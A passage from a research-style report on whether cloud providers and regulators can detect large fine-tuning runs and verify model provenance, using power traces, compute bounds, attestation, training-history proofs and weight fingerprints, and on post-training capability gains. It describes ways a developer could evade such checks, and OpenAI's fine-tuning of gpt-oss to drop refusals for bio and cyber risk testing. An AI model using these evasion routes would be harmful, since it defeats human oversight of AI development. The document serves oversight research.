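These differences are inputs to a model of the signal, so a detector that used them successfully on simulated power data would only be recovering what the modeller had put in. The speed of the cycle is an especially doubtful clue because it depends on the batch size.

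*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) recorded power use during a benchmark that fine-tunes Llama 2 70B on varying numbers of servers. The power swings were consistent with ordinary synchronized training, in which GPUs alternate between computing and exchanging data. In this benchmark, the GPUs also moved optimizer data to and from the host's memory. A developer could use the same software for pretraining.

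A direct test would train one model twice, once from random weights and once from pretrained weights, with the same hardware, software, batch size and text length. Both runs would do the same arithmetic, so there is no obvious reason for a classifier to do much better than guessing. It might do better on real customers' jobs, because fine-tuning jobs tend to be smaller and shorter, but it would then be detecting size, which billing records already show.

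### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA

Wang and colleagues recorded power every 100 milliseconds during full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA. LoRA does less work per step than full fine-tuning, but the two took a similar time per step, and their power rose and fell at similar rates. QLoRA was the slowest of the three, and its power changed more gradually. The overall spread of power levels was broadly similar for all three, so a provider would learn little about the fine-tuning method from average power.

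The pauses for saving checkpoints differed more visibly. In Wang and colleagues' recordings of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, they were longest with full fine-tuning, shorter with LoRA and shortest with QLoRA. That makes sense if a LoRA job saves only its small added matrices. However, the standard settings in these experiments saved a checkpoint every four updates, so pauses were unusually frequent. Solar Open's engineers lost about an hour of training per abnormal stop, so they probably saved checkpoints roughly two hours apart.

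The optimizer update should differ most, and we can estimate by how much. With Adam, updating one parameter means reading about 14 bytes (its gradient and the optimizer's data) and writing about 14 (the new optimizer data and weight). An H200 can move 4.8 terabytes per second to and from its memory.

| Job on LLaMA-7B | Trainable parameters | Data moved per update | Shortest possible update |
|---|---|---|---|
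| Full fine-tuning | 6.7 billion | 188 GB | 39 milliseconds |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 13 million | 0.36 GB | 0.08 milliseconds |

Real updates take longer than these minimums because the software adds delays. The roughly 500-fold gap, along with LoRA's shorter backward pass, still explains why Gargiulo and Kulp found that LoRA leaves a shorter mark. Neither update would show clearly in Wang and colleagues' data, which can't resolve events shorter than 100 milliseconds.

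The headline accuracies don't measure how well the classifiers handle LoRA. Only 42 of Rahman and Tajdari's 867 training runs, about 5%, were undisguised LoRA jobs. If those jobs also made up about 5% of the windows, the classifier could have missed more than a fifth of the LoRA windows and still reached its recall of 98.90%. LoRA makes up a third of Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings, but they count LoRA and full fine-tuning as one class. Their published recordings label the two separately, so other researchers could test how well current measurements tell them apart.

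### How often a flag would be right

A classifier that is accurate in the laboratory can still raise mostly false alarms when few jobs are training. Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 jobs, 100 of them training, and Rahman and Tajdari's error rates apply to whole jobs. The classifier would flag 98.9% of the training jobs, or about 99, and 3.06% of the others, or about 303. Only about a quarter of the 402 flags would be correct.

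The result depends heavily on how common training is:

| Share of jobs that are training | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |

In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97.39% of the flags were correct, which implies that slightly over half of the windows came from training. Few providers would see so large a share. In the two Acme clusters, pretraining made up only about 1% and 3% of jobs. At those rates, between a fifth and a half of the flags would be correct, even if the classifier never flagged fine-tuning. It does flag fine-tuning, so a provider looking only for pretraining would have even more flags to dismiss. Checking only large jobs, which are more often training, would raise the share of correct flags.

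The calculation is simplified, because Rahman and Tajdari report these error rates for 30-second windows. A GPU that runs inference for an hour produces 120 such windows, and at a rate of 3.06% about four would raise a false alarm. A provider that acted on any single alarm would soon flag almost every long inference job. Waiting until most of a job's windows were classified as training would remove scattered errors, but it would not help with an inference job that resembles training throughout.

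Kimpson's rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours is roughly 30 times lower than four an hour. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because Kimpson's permitted work consisted only of declared workloads that the monitor already had recordings of. Kimpson also found that incomplete or corrupt recordings of that work can undermine the method. A cloud provider's customers start new kinds of job all the time, so its monitor would often lack suitable recordings.

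### From the laboratory to a provider's cluster

The experiments were far smaller than real training runs. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one server, and their runs lasted under three minutes on average. Their 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total, roughly as much as the shorter of Olmo Hybrid's two supervised fine-tuning runs. Gargiulo and Kulp's 930 recordings total 78 minutes on one GPU and used models of at most 21 billion parameters. These studies therefore held constant job size and duration, the two things that most often separate pretraining from ordinary fine-tuning.

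Larger training jobs may be easier to recognize. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of multi-GPU training even when they left that type of job out of the fitting data. They argue that traffic between GPUs provides extra clues, which is plausible because large jobs exchange more data. But they did not run any jobs across several servers, where traffic takes a different route and faults interrupt the work.

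The experiments also covered a narrow range of other workloads. Rahman and Tajdari list serving many users at once and large-scale data processing among the gaps in their coverage. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contain only forward passes over batches of text, without the token-by-token generation that occupies much of a chatbot's time. Real customers' jobs could therefore produce more false alarms than the published rates suggest. Both teams used only NVIDIA chips, so their results might not apply to Google's TPUs or Amazon's accelerators. Rahman and Tajdari also assume that nobody has altered the readings, which a provider can't take for granted without attested telemetry.

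A provider without such monitoring has to rely on scheduler records, which reveal much less. *OmniPilot* (Balamurugan and Bush, 2026) searched the records of about 500,000 jobs on Harvard's Kempner AI cluster for inference jobs, in order to predict how fast language models would run on different GPUs. Only 903 jobs, fewer than 1 in 500, were recognizable as something like vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

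The other jobs may well have included a lot of inference. The records covered how hard each job used its GPUs and whether it finished successfully, but not which model or program it ran. Balamurugan and Bush could have learned more from the users' job scripts, but chose not to read them for privacy reasons. Cloud providers face the same limit with their customers' code.

Averages over whole jobs in the Harvard data can also mislead, because they include the quiet period while a server starts up. When Balamurugan and Bush counted only the time spent answering requests, average GPU activity rose from 21% to 51% and average power from 132 to 189 watts. The cluster's monitoring software read the hardware only once a minute, which is too infrequent to capture the pattern of training steps that last a few seconds. To use Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, a provider would have to take readings about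 once a second and analyze them in short windows.

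## Can a provider tell whether a run started from an existing model?

A provider can sometimes show that a run was too small to have produced its model from random weights. If the run was large, the provider can't tell from the hardware whether it started from an existing model, and needs either the customer's cooperation or access to the finished model.

### Loading a checkpoint

A fine-tuning job has to load its base model before the first training step. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per weight, the job reads 140 gigabytes. Providers could notice this, because they meter the data that enters a cluster and sometimes bill for it, as Heim and colleagues point out. A run that starts from random weights has no model to load, since the software generates the weights.

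Loading a checkpoint doesn't show that a run is fine-tuning an existing model, because a pretraining run also loads one when it resumes after a failure, and so does a server that answers users' questions. Solar Open's pretraining took 224 sessions, nearly all of which would have begun by loading a checkpoint.

The amount of data a job reads is a better clue. A resumed run normally loads the optimizer's data and a more precise copy of the weights, about 12 bytes per parameter or 840 gigabytes in this example. Published base models usually come without the optimizer's data. Fine-tuning also uses less text. At 4 bytes per token, a dataset of 1 billion tokens takes 4 gigabytes, while 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text take 60 terabytes. A job that reads 140 gigabytes at the start and then only a few more is probably fine-tuning.

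These figures come from file sizes, not measurements of real jobs, and a customer can easily obscure them by copying the weights to the servers days before the run or keeping the optimizer's data on local disks. A customer who moves a half-finished pretraining run from another provider also arrives with a large checkpoint.

### Runs too short to start from random weights

A large model needs a minimum amount of text to become useful, and the minimum grows with the model. If a developer trains on k tokens per parameter, the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives

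minimum compute ≈ 6 × k × parameters²

Past models suggest values for k. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, lists training compute of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 and 5.76 × 10²³ for DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, or about 1.7 and 20 tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 used about 170, so GPT-3's ratio is a very low minimum by current standards.

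If each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model takes 35,000 accelerator-hours at GPT-3's ratio of training tokens to parameters and 400,000 at Chinchilla's. The table compares four jobs on a model of this size with those figures.

| Job on a 70-billion-parameter model | Accelerator-hours | Could it have started from random weights? |
|---|---|---|
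| Full fine-tuning, 1 billion tokens | 290 | No, it is 120 times too short |
| Full fine-tuning, 50 billion tokens | 15,000 | Very unlikely, it is under half the lower figure |
| Continued pretraining, 1 trillion tokens | 290,000 | Yes, though with less text than Chinchilla had |
| Pretraining, 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 million | Yes |

However, the provider has to know how large the model is, and memory gives only an upper limit. Suppose a customer uses 16 H100s for 18 hours. The GPUs have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for full training of a model with at most 80 billion parameters. In 18 hours they can perform about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, enough to pretrain a model of at most 6.4 billion parameters at GPT-3's ratio, or 1.9 billion at Chinchilla's. If the model has more than 6.4 billion parameters, it must have started from trained weights.

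Full memory doesn't prove that a job is training a large model. The job could be training 16 copies of a small model side by side, and training software often reserves most of the memory whether or not the job needs it.

Gradient traffic can supply the missing lower limit if the job has several replicas. Suppose the customer runs the same fine-tuning job on 128 accelerators, and each sends 15.3 gigabytes of gradients per step, as in the earlier example. The estimated model size depends on how many accelerators share each replica. Even with only two, it is 7.8 billion parameters, too many to train from random weights with the job's compute. The job could have started from random weights only if every accelerator held a complete model of about 3.9 billion parameters.

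The calculation works best as a check on what a customer claims. If the customer says the job is pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model, a bill for 290 accelerator-hours is enough to refute the claim. The calculation can't show whose weights the job started from. One session of a long pretraining run also looks far too short until the provider links it to the other sessions. For Cursor's runs, which used several times as much compute as their base model, the calculation would give no sign of an earlier model.

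### The training loss

A provider that could see a job's starting loss could tell random weights from trained ones. The loss for a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an untrained model gives each token a probability of about 1 in 100,000, so its loss starts near 11.5. A trained base model typically starts near 2 on ordinary text.

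The provider can't see the starting loss, because it exists only in the customer's program and logs. The accelerators perform the same multiplications whether the loss is 11.5 or 2. A customer could share the loss curve, but could also fake it. Even a genuine curve wouldn't distinguish a new fine-tuning job from a resumed pretraining run, because both start with a low loss.

### What Heim and colleagues judged feasible

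In 2024 Heim and colleagues rated workload classification "likely feasible" for large-scale pretraining and inference. Their rating does not include the enhancement stage, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, although they say scale and other attributes can distinguish the stages.

For frontier pretraining, they expected tens of thousands of accelerators, fairly constant utilization, regular communication patterns and little traffic to outside networks. A long continued-pretraining run would have all these features. Reinforcement learning spread over several clusters, as in Cursor's case, would lack at least the last. A classifier built on these features would therefore probably label continued pretraining as pretraining, and might miss reinforcement learning altogether.

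The process that they propose does not rely on automatic classification alone:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. Most providers specialize, so the list may be short.
2. It records labelled measurements from jobs on each configuration, perhaps pooling data with other providers.
3. It sets thresholds or trains a classifier, and tests them on the recordings.
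4. When a customer asks for one of the listed configurations, the provider verifies the customer's identity and collects a declaration of what the hardware or any very large job is for.
5. It compares the declaration with the automatic classification and follows up where the two disagree or the classifier is uncertain.

Most of this is routine work, because cloud providers often already collect such measurements. Follow-up is likely to be the main burden. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if false alarms lead to reports to a regulator.

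A provider would have to rely on the customer's declaration to know what weights a run started from. The automatic check can flag a customer who declares fine-tuning and then uses 16,384 accelerators for 11 days, but not one who declares pretraining while continuing to train someone else's model.

### What a cooperating customer could prove

Providers could easily start asking customers to name the base model now, but voluntary records are poor. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites earlier research that found over 60% of the models on Hugging Face's public site document no parent, and nobody verifies the entries that do exist. Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5.

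A customer could support a declaration with a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing any part of the file produces a completely different hash. If the hash of the weights a job loaded matches that of a published model, the provider knows the base model. But the customer could report the hash of a file the job never used.

Attested execution, a form of confidential computing, is meant to prevent that. Ansari describes how it works on NVIDIA's H100. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip, and the chip checks at startup that its firmware is genuine, then signs a report that others can verify. To prove which weights a run started from, the training program would run in the protected part of the hardware and hash the weights it loads, and the signed report would include that hash.

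A run may have started from a published model even if the hash of its starting weights matches none, because changing a single weight before loading gives a new hash. It would be safer to require customers who claim to be pretraining to prove that their program generated the starting weights randomly.

Ansari rates attestation of this kind on accelerators as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The main obstacle Ansari identifies is that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support multi-GPU jobs. Ansari took this from an earlier work and notes that NVIDIA planned to add support in its next generation of chips, so the limit may be out of date. Security is a longer-lasting problem, as researchers repeatedly broke Intel's SGX, an older protected environment for CPUs.

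In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that chips could report the compute, data and training techniques used in a run without exposing the model. They list tamper resistance, privacy and support for many different cluster layouts among the unsolved problems.

### Proving a training history

A developer could document the whole run instead of certifying one moment. In Shavit's proposal, firmware on each chip occasionally records a hash of the part of the model in that chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript with the training data, the settings and a series of checkpoints. An inspector can then pick two neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them and check whether the result is close to what the developer reported.

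An obvious way for a developer to cheat is to report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the final weights of the one before. Shavit suggests requiring every run to generate its initial weights from a short seed with a known random-number generator, so that an inspector can recreate them.

That rule would settle the question for pretraining, but an honest developer who is fine-tuning couldn't follow it, because no seed produces trained weights like Kimi K2.5's. The developer would have to present the transcript of the base model's training, which Cursor, for example, would have needed to get from Moonshot. Alternatively, the inspector could accept a published checkpoint as a legitimate starting point and identify it by its hash.

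Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed the idea further in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, observing that anyone can forge a training history by declaring that the final weights were the initial ones. In their scheme, a hash of the entire dataset plus a small random number provides the seed that determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of the data changes both, so a developer can't choose a convenient starting point and then find data to fit it.

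An inspector can also use the fact that a model briefly predicts text better just after training on it. At each checkpoint, the inspector tests whether the model has an unusually low loss on the data it supposedly just saw. This exposes invented checkpoints without repeating the training.

One of their experiments resembles the case of a hidden base model. They joined the first nine checkpoints of one GPT-2 run to the later checkpoints of another, as a developer might do to hide how the second model began. The weights jumped at the join, and the model after the join had not memorized the earlier training data. When they smoothed the jump by averaging the two models, the averaged checkpoints failed the memory test.

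Their new tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute when they sample 1% of the data. Repeating selected segments takes more compute, and the developer has to store all the checkpoints, each of which can take terabytes for a large model. Shavit estimates that a verifier would also need to inspect about 770 chips a year at an owner of 100,000 to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end.

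The method is far from ready for commercial runs. Choi and colleagues tried it on models of up to about a billion parameters. The inspector must see the data and weights, and needs hardware that can reproduce the training. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because nobody can fix the data in advance when the model generates it during the run, so Composer 2's history would have a large gap. Ansari puts training-history proofs in the "requires R&D" group too, and expects development to take 18 months to four years, with roughly four more years before such mechanisms are widespread.

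### Testing the finished model

A model's weights remain recognizably related to the ones it started from, even after a long training run. A provider, regulator or rival with access to two models can therefore test whether they share an origin.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether one model was trained from another. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units whose order is arbitrary and depends only on the random starting weights. Training adjusts the units but doesn't reorder them, so if two models share starting weights, unit 5 in one is most similar to unit 5 in the other. The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and measures how well the pairs follow the original order, since the pairing is random for unrelated models.

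Their hardest case was Llemma, a mathematics model that had received 750 billion tokens of further training after Llama 2, or 37.5% of the text used to pretrain Llama 2. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that takes about 22,000 accelerator-hours at the speed assumed above, while pretraining such a model at Chinchilla's ratio would take only about 4,100. Accelerator-hours would therefore not have revealed that Llemma started from an existing model, but its weights showed the link beyond doubt. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different random weights, and the test correctly did not link them.

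A customer can defeat this version by shuffling the units, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Zhu and colleagues' second version compares the units' activity on sample text and withstands shuffling. The test in *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) also withstands shuffling but uses only the weights. It multiplies matrices within each layer so that the order of the units cancels out. The test works only on models with the same number of layers and the same width, and it doesn't show which of two models came first, though the dates of a training run would normally settle that.

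Other recent methods compare statistical properties of the weights. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) builds a compact fingerprint from one type of weight matrix in every layer. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to distinguish models that share a base from models that only belong to the same series.

The best-known dispute over whether one company's model was derived from another's involved *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which compared how much attention weights vary from layer to layer in models from several companies. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the curves showing this variation in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models usually reach 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. The analysis disappeared from the public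 repository where it had been posted, and no neutral party could repeat it.

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA, a free tool, partly in response. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the full 15 gigabytes and compares the sample with 37 known base models. A check takes about two minutes on a laptop.

A provider that can't see the weights may still be able to tell from the model's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same prompts to a suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated models. They count how often each of the others gives the same next word as the suspect. If the possible parent agrees with the suspect significantly more often than any unrelated model does, they conclude that one derives from the other.

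*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test based on the tendency of models to memorize later training text better than earlier text. If how well a suspect model has memorized the base model's training text tracks the order in which the base model was trained on it, the suspect almost certainly derives from the base model. Only someone who knows that order can run the test, which usually means the base model's developer.

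| Test | Access to the suspect model | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | All weights | 21 with 7 billion parameters | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 |
| Thakur and Khoury | All weights | Small models; 10 public models of the Llama 2 type | No errors |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | A small sample of the weights | 15 public models against 8 possible bases | 13 of 13 parents correct, no false match in 107 unrelated pairs |
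| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to 3,000 prompts, or 500 well-chosen ones | Over 600 with up to 4 billion parameters | 90–95% of matches correct, 80–90% of derived models found |
| *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* | Answers to prompts | Over 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters | Chance of a coincidence at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases |

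The tests on weights are accurate and take little enough compute to use now, but some were evaluated on small samples. modelDNA made no false matches in 107 pairs, but its true false-match rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, it would average roughly one false match each time it compared a model with its 37 bases. The tests on answers make more mistakes. Nikolić and colleagues expect theirs to weaken after heavy modification, and their models were hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K2.5. A long reinforcement-learning run like Cursor's would be a much harder case.

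The starting model may itself derive from another model, which also complicates the answer. Composer 2, for example, descends from both Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that returns a set of models containing all the true ancestors at a chosen level of confidence. The method worked on 455 models from Hugging Face.

All these tests need a candidate base model to compare against. A company can start from its own earlier model, as MiniMax did with MiniMax-M1, and if it never published that model, outsiders would have nothing to compare. The provider also normally has neither the customer's weights nor permission to read them. The tests could complement attestation here, with the customer running modelDNA's sampling inside protected hardware and handing over only the signed fingerprint, which takes about 1.5 megabytes. Unlike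 a hash, the fingerprint would still match the base after small changes to the weights.

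## Why do large fine-tuning runs matter for the oversight of capabilities?

Governments use training compute as a rough guide to what an AI model can do. From 2018 to 2023 this mostly meant pretraining compute, because developers improved language models chiefly by pretraining them on more text with more compute. Developers now add a large part of a model's abilities after pretraining, sometimes with little extra compute and sometimes at a different company, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. An overseer who assesses a model when pretraining ends, or who looks only for large pretraining runs, could therefore underestimate its abilities. Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own compute figures. None of them can independently check whether a developer used fine-tuning to get round a threshold.

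How much this matters depends on how much the later training adds and how much compute it takes.

### What DeepSeek-R1 gained after pretraining

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives unusually full figures for both. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters (37 billion active per token) and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The team first built R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to this base, without supervised fine-tuning. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, coding and logic. Simple programs checked whether each final answer was correct and in the required format. Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

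R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so the team made R1 from the same base in several rounds, alternating supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Accelerators | Time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 H800 | 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for supervised fine-tuning | – | – | 5,000 | $10,000 |
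| R1 | 512 H800 | 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total is about 5.5% of the 2.664 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek counted for pretraining V3, but the share of the arithmetic was smaller. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers, with a maximum length of 32,768 tokens for most of the run and 65,536 at the end. If every answer had reached the maximum, and each token took 2 FLOP per active weight to generate and 6 to train on, the run would have used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ used for pretraining. The real figure must be lower, because few answers would have been that long.

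The $294,000 doesn't include the base model or the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a 30-billion-parameter model. Such experiments can cost far more than the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies, they estimate 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax over roughly the following year. But a developer who copies a published method can skip many of the experiments, so DeepSeek's figure may be a fair guide to what that developer would pay.

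| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating (competition programming) | 1134 | 2029 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software repairs) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5% | 90.8% |
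| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

The V3 column shows the chat model, which had already had some fine-tuning, so the table understates the gain over the base model. The gains are largest in mathematics and competition programming, where a program can check the answers. DeepSeek says the gain in software repair was smaller because evaluations there are slow, which had kept it from applying much reinforcement learning.

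Other models can acquire some of these abilities through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek trained six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples that came mostly from its reasoning models. The resulting models reasoned better than the original chat versions. DeepSeek went through the dataset, about 4.3 billion tokens, two or three times. By the usual rule, this takes 2,500 to 3,800 accelerator-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model, about as much compute as a small pretraining run.

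### How much compute the leading laboratories spend after pretraining

The largest American laboratories publish much less. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and they attribute 18 months of improvement to post-training alone. They are analysts at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, and their report is not a disclosure by OpenAI.

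In DeepSeek's benchmark comparison, GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME 2024 and o1 scored 79.2%. On GPQA Diamond, the scores were 49.9% and 75.7%. If OpenAI built o1 without pretraining a new base model, an overseer who waited for a new pretraining run would have found none behind these gains.

The available estimates of post-training compute differ enormously between developers:

| Model | Compute after pretraining, compared with pretraining | Basis |
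|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, at launch | Probably under 5% | Kourabi and Patel's estimate |
| Alibaba's Qwen models, early 2026 | About 5% | Kourabi and Patel's estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 5.5% of the GPU-hours | DeepSeek's figures |
| Composer 1.5 | More than 100% | Cursor's disclosure |
| Composer 2.5 | More than 500% | Cursor's figure of 85% of the total |

The Composer 1.5 figure comes from a company blog post, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), which also reports that Cursor reached it by increasing reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base. Kourabi and Patel add that Google spent more on post-training for Gemini 3 than for Gemini 2.5, but still little compared with other laboratories. They give no percentage for OpenAI or Anthropic.

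Post-training can still be important despite the low figures. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, explains in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* that reinforcement learning started from such a small base that developers could multiply its compute by 10 or 100 before doubling a model's total. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds 9% to the total, and a hundredfold increase makes the two stages equal.

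Large fine-tuning runs create two problems for an overseer who counts FLOP. A run like DeepSeek-R1's hardly changes the total but greatly changes the model's abilities in some areas. Composer 2.5's fine-tuning increases the total several times over, but an overseer who looks only at pretraining would record just the base model's share.

### OpenAI's test of how far fine-tuning could push gpt-oss

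In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Other people can train the models further, and OpenAI can't monitor that training or withdraw the models. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous further training could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system to fine-tune it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

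"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker who has technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars for GPU time, but who could not build a model comparable to OpenAI's gpt-oss from scratch. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, more than three times what DeepSeek-R1 took. Controls on pretraining would not stop this attacker, because OpenAI has already done the pretraining.

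The team made one version that no longer refused harmful requests, another that they also trained on biology tasks with web browsing, and a third that they trained on hacking puzzles. They compared these with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, where possible, with human experts. In biology, they also compared them with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Tests | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
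|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests used by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the strongest, often by a small margin |
| Four biology tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Hacking puzzles and simulated networks | Worse or equal on every test | Not compared |

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which it considers a model to significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in either area. OpenAI then released the models.

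The training clearly improved the model's results in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the gain was within the margin of error, and no version broke into the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early, which training on hacking puzzles did little to fix.

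OpenAI was assessing its own product, but it probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add to the risk. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what the other open models could do. Other choices could have made gpt-oss look safer than it is. The training data was limited, the tools were simple, and nobody tried restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open releases, each slightly better than the last, could eventually reach the High capability level without any single release appearing to matter.

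The study's standard of comparison is now out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the company's first to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity. Open models have also improved quickly. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute as finding that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

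The institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3 in a simulated attack on a company network. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. These tests didn't repeat OpenAI's fine-tuning experiment, but they show that an attacker in 2026 would start from a much stronger model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers always test models under adversarial fine-tuning before releasing their weights.

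### How much reinforcement learning returns per unit of compute

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), Ord argues that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently, which would make the size of such a run a poor guide to its results. He compares how much information each kind of training gives a model to learn from. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but by late pretraining the model can guess much of the text, so each token provides only about 3 new bits.

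In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether it succeeded or failed, which is at most 1 bit. This is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. On tasks that take a person more than an hour, an attempt can run to a million tokens, which makes it about 3 million times less. Ord estimates that the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

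Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Bits also differ in value, since learning that a solution failed may help more than learning the exact wording of a careless web comment. For example, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts produced at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were correct, well under a megabyte, and its AIME score rose by 62 percentage points.

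Ord suggests that reinforcement learning can produce strong results from little information because it gives models depth in the areas developers choose to train on, but little breadth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects, so a better score on one test used to suggest improvement in many untested areas. He expects this to become less true as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Overseers could then see little change in a model's general scores while it becomes much more capable in one dangerous area, or see it score well on popular benchmarks without a matching rise in other abilities.

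Ord also argues that much of the benefit comes from the longer answers that models learn to use productively, which require compute each time someone uses the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reconstructs his calculation, which uses two curves that OpenAI published when it announced o1. Using 100 times more compute to answer each question raised the AIME score from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to about 66%.

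The training curve is roughly half as steep, so a gain that takes 100 times more compute at use time would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning. This result is sensitive to rounding, since 33 points is slightly more than half of 60, and using those numbers directly gives a factor of about 4,300.

Epoch AI agrees that giving a model more time to think is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks it can already sometimes solve. It adds that reinforcement learning lets models solve some tasks that no amount of thinking time would have solved before. But it regards the 10,000 figure as unreliable, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's compute axis and the curves contain few points.

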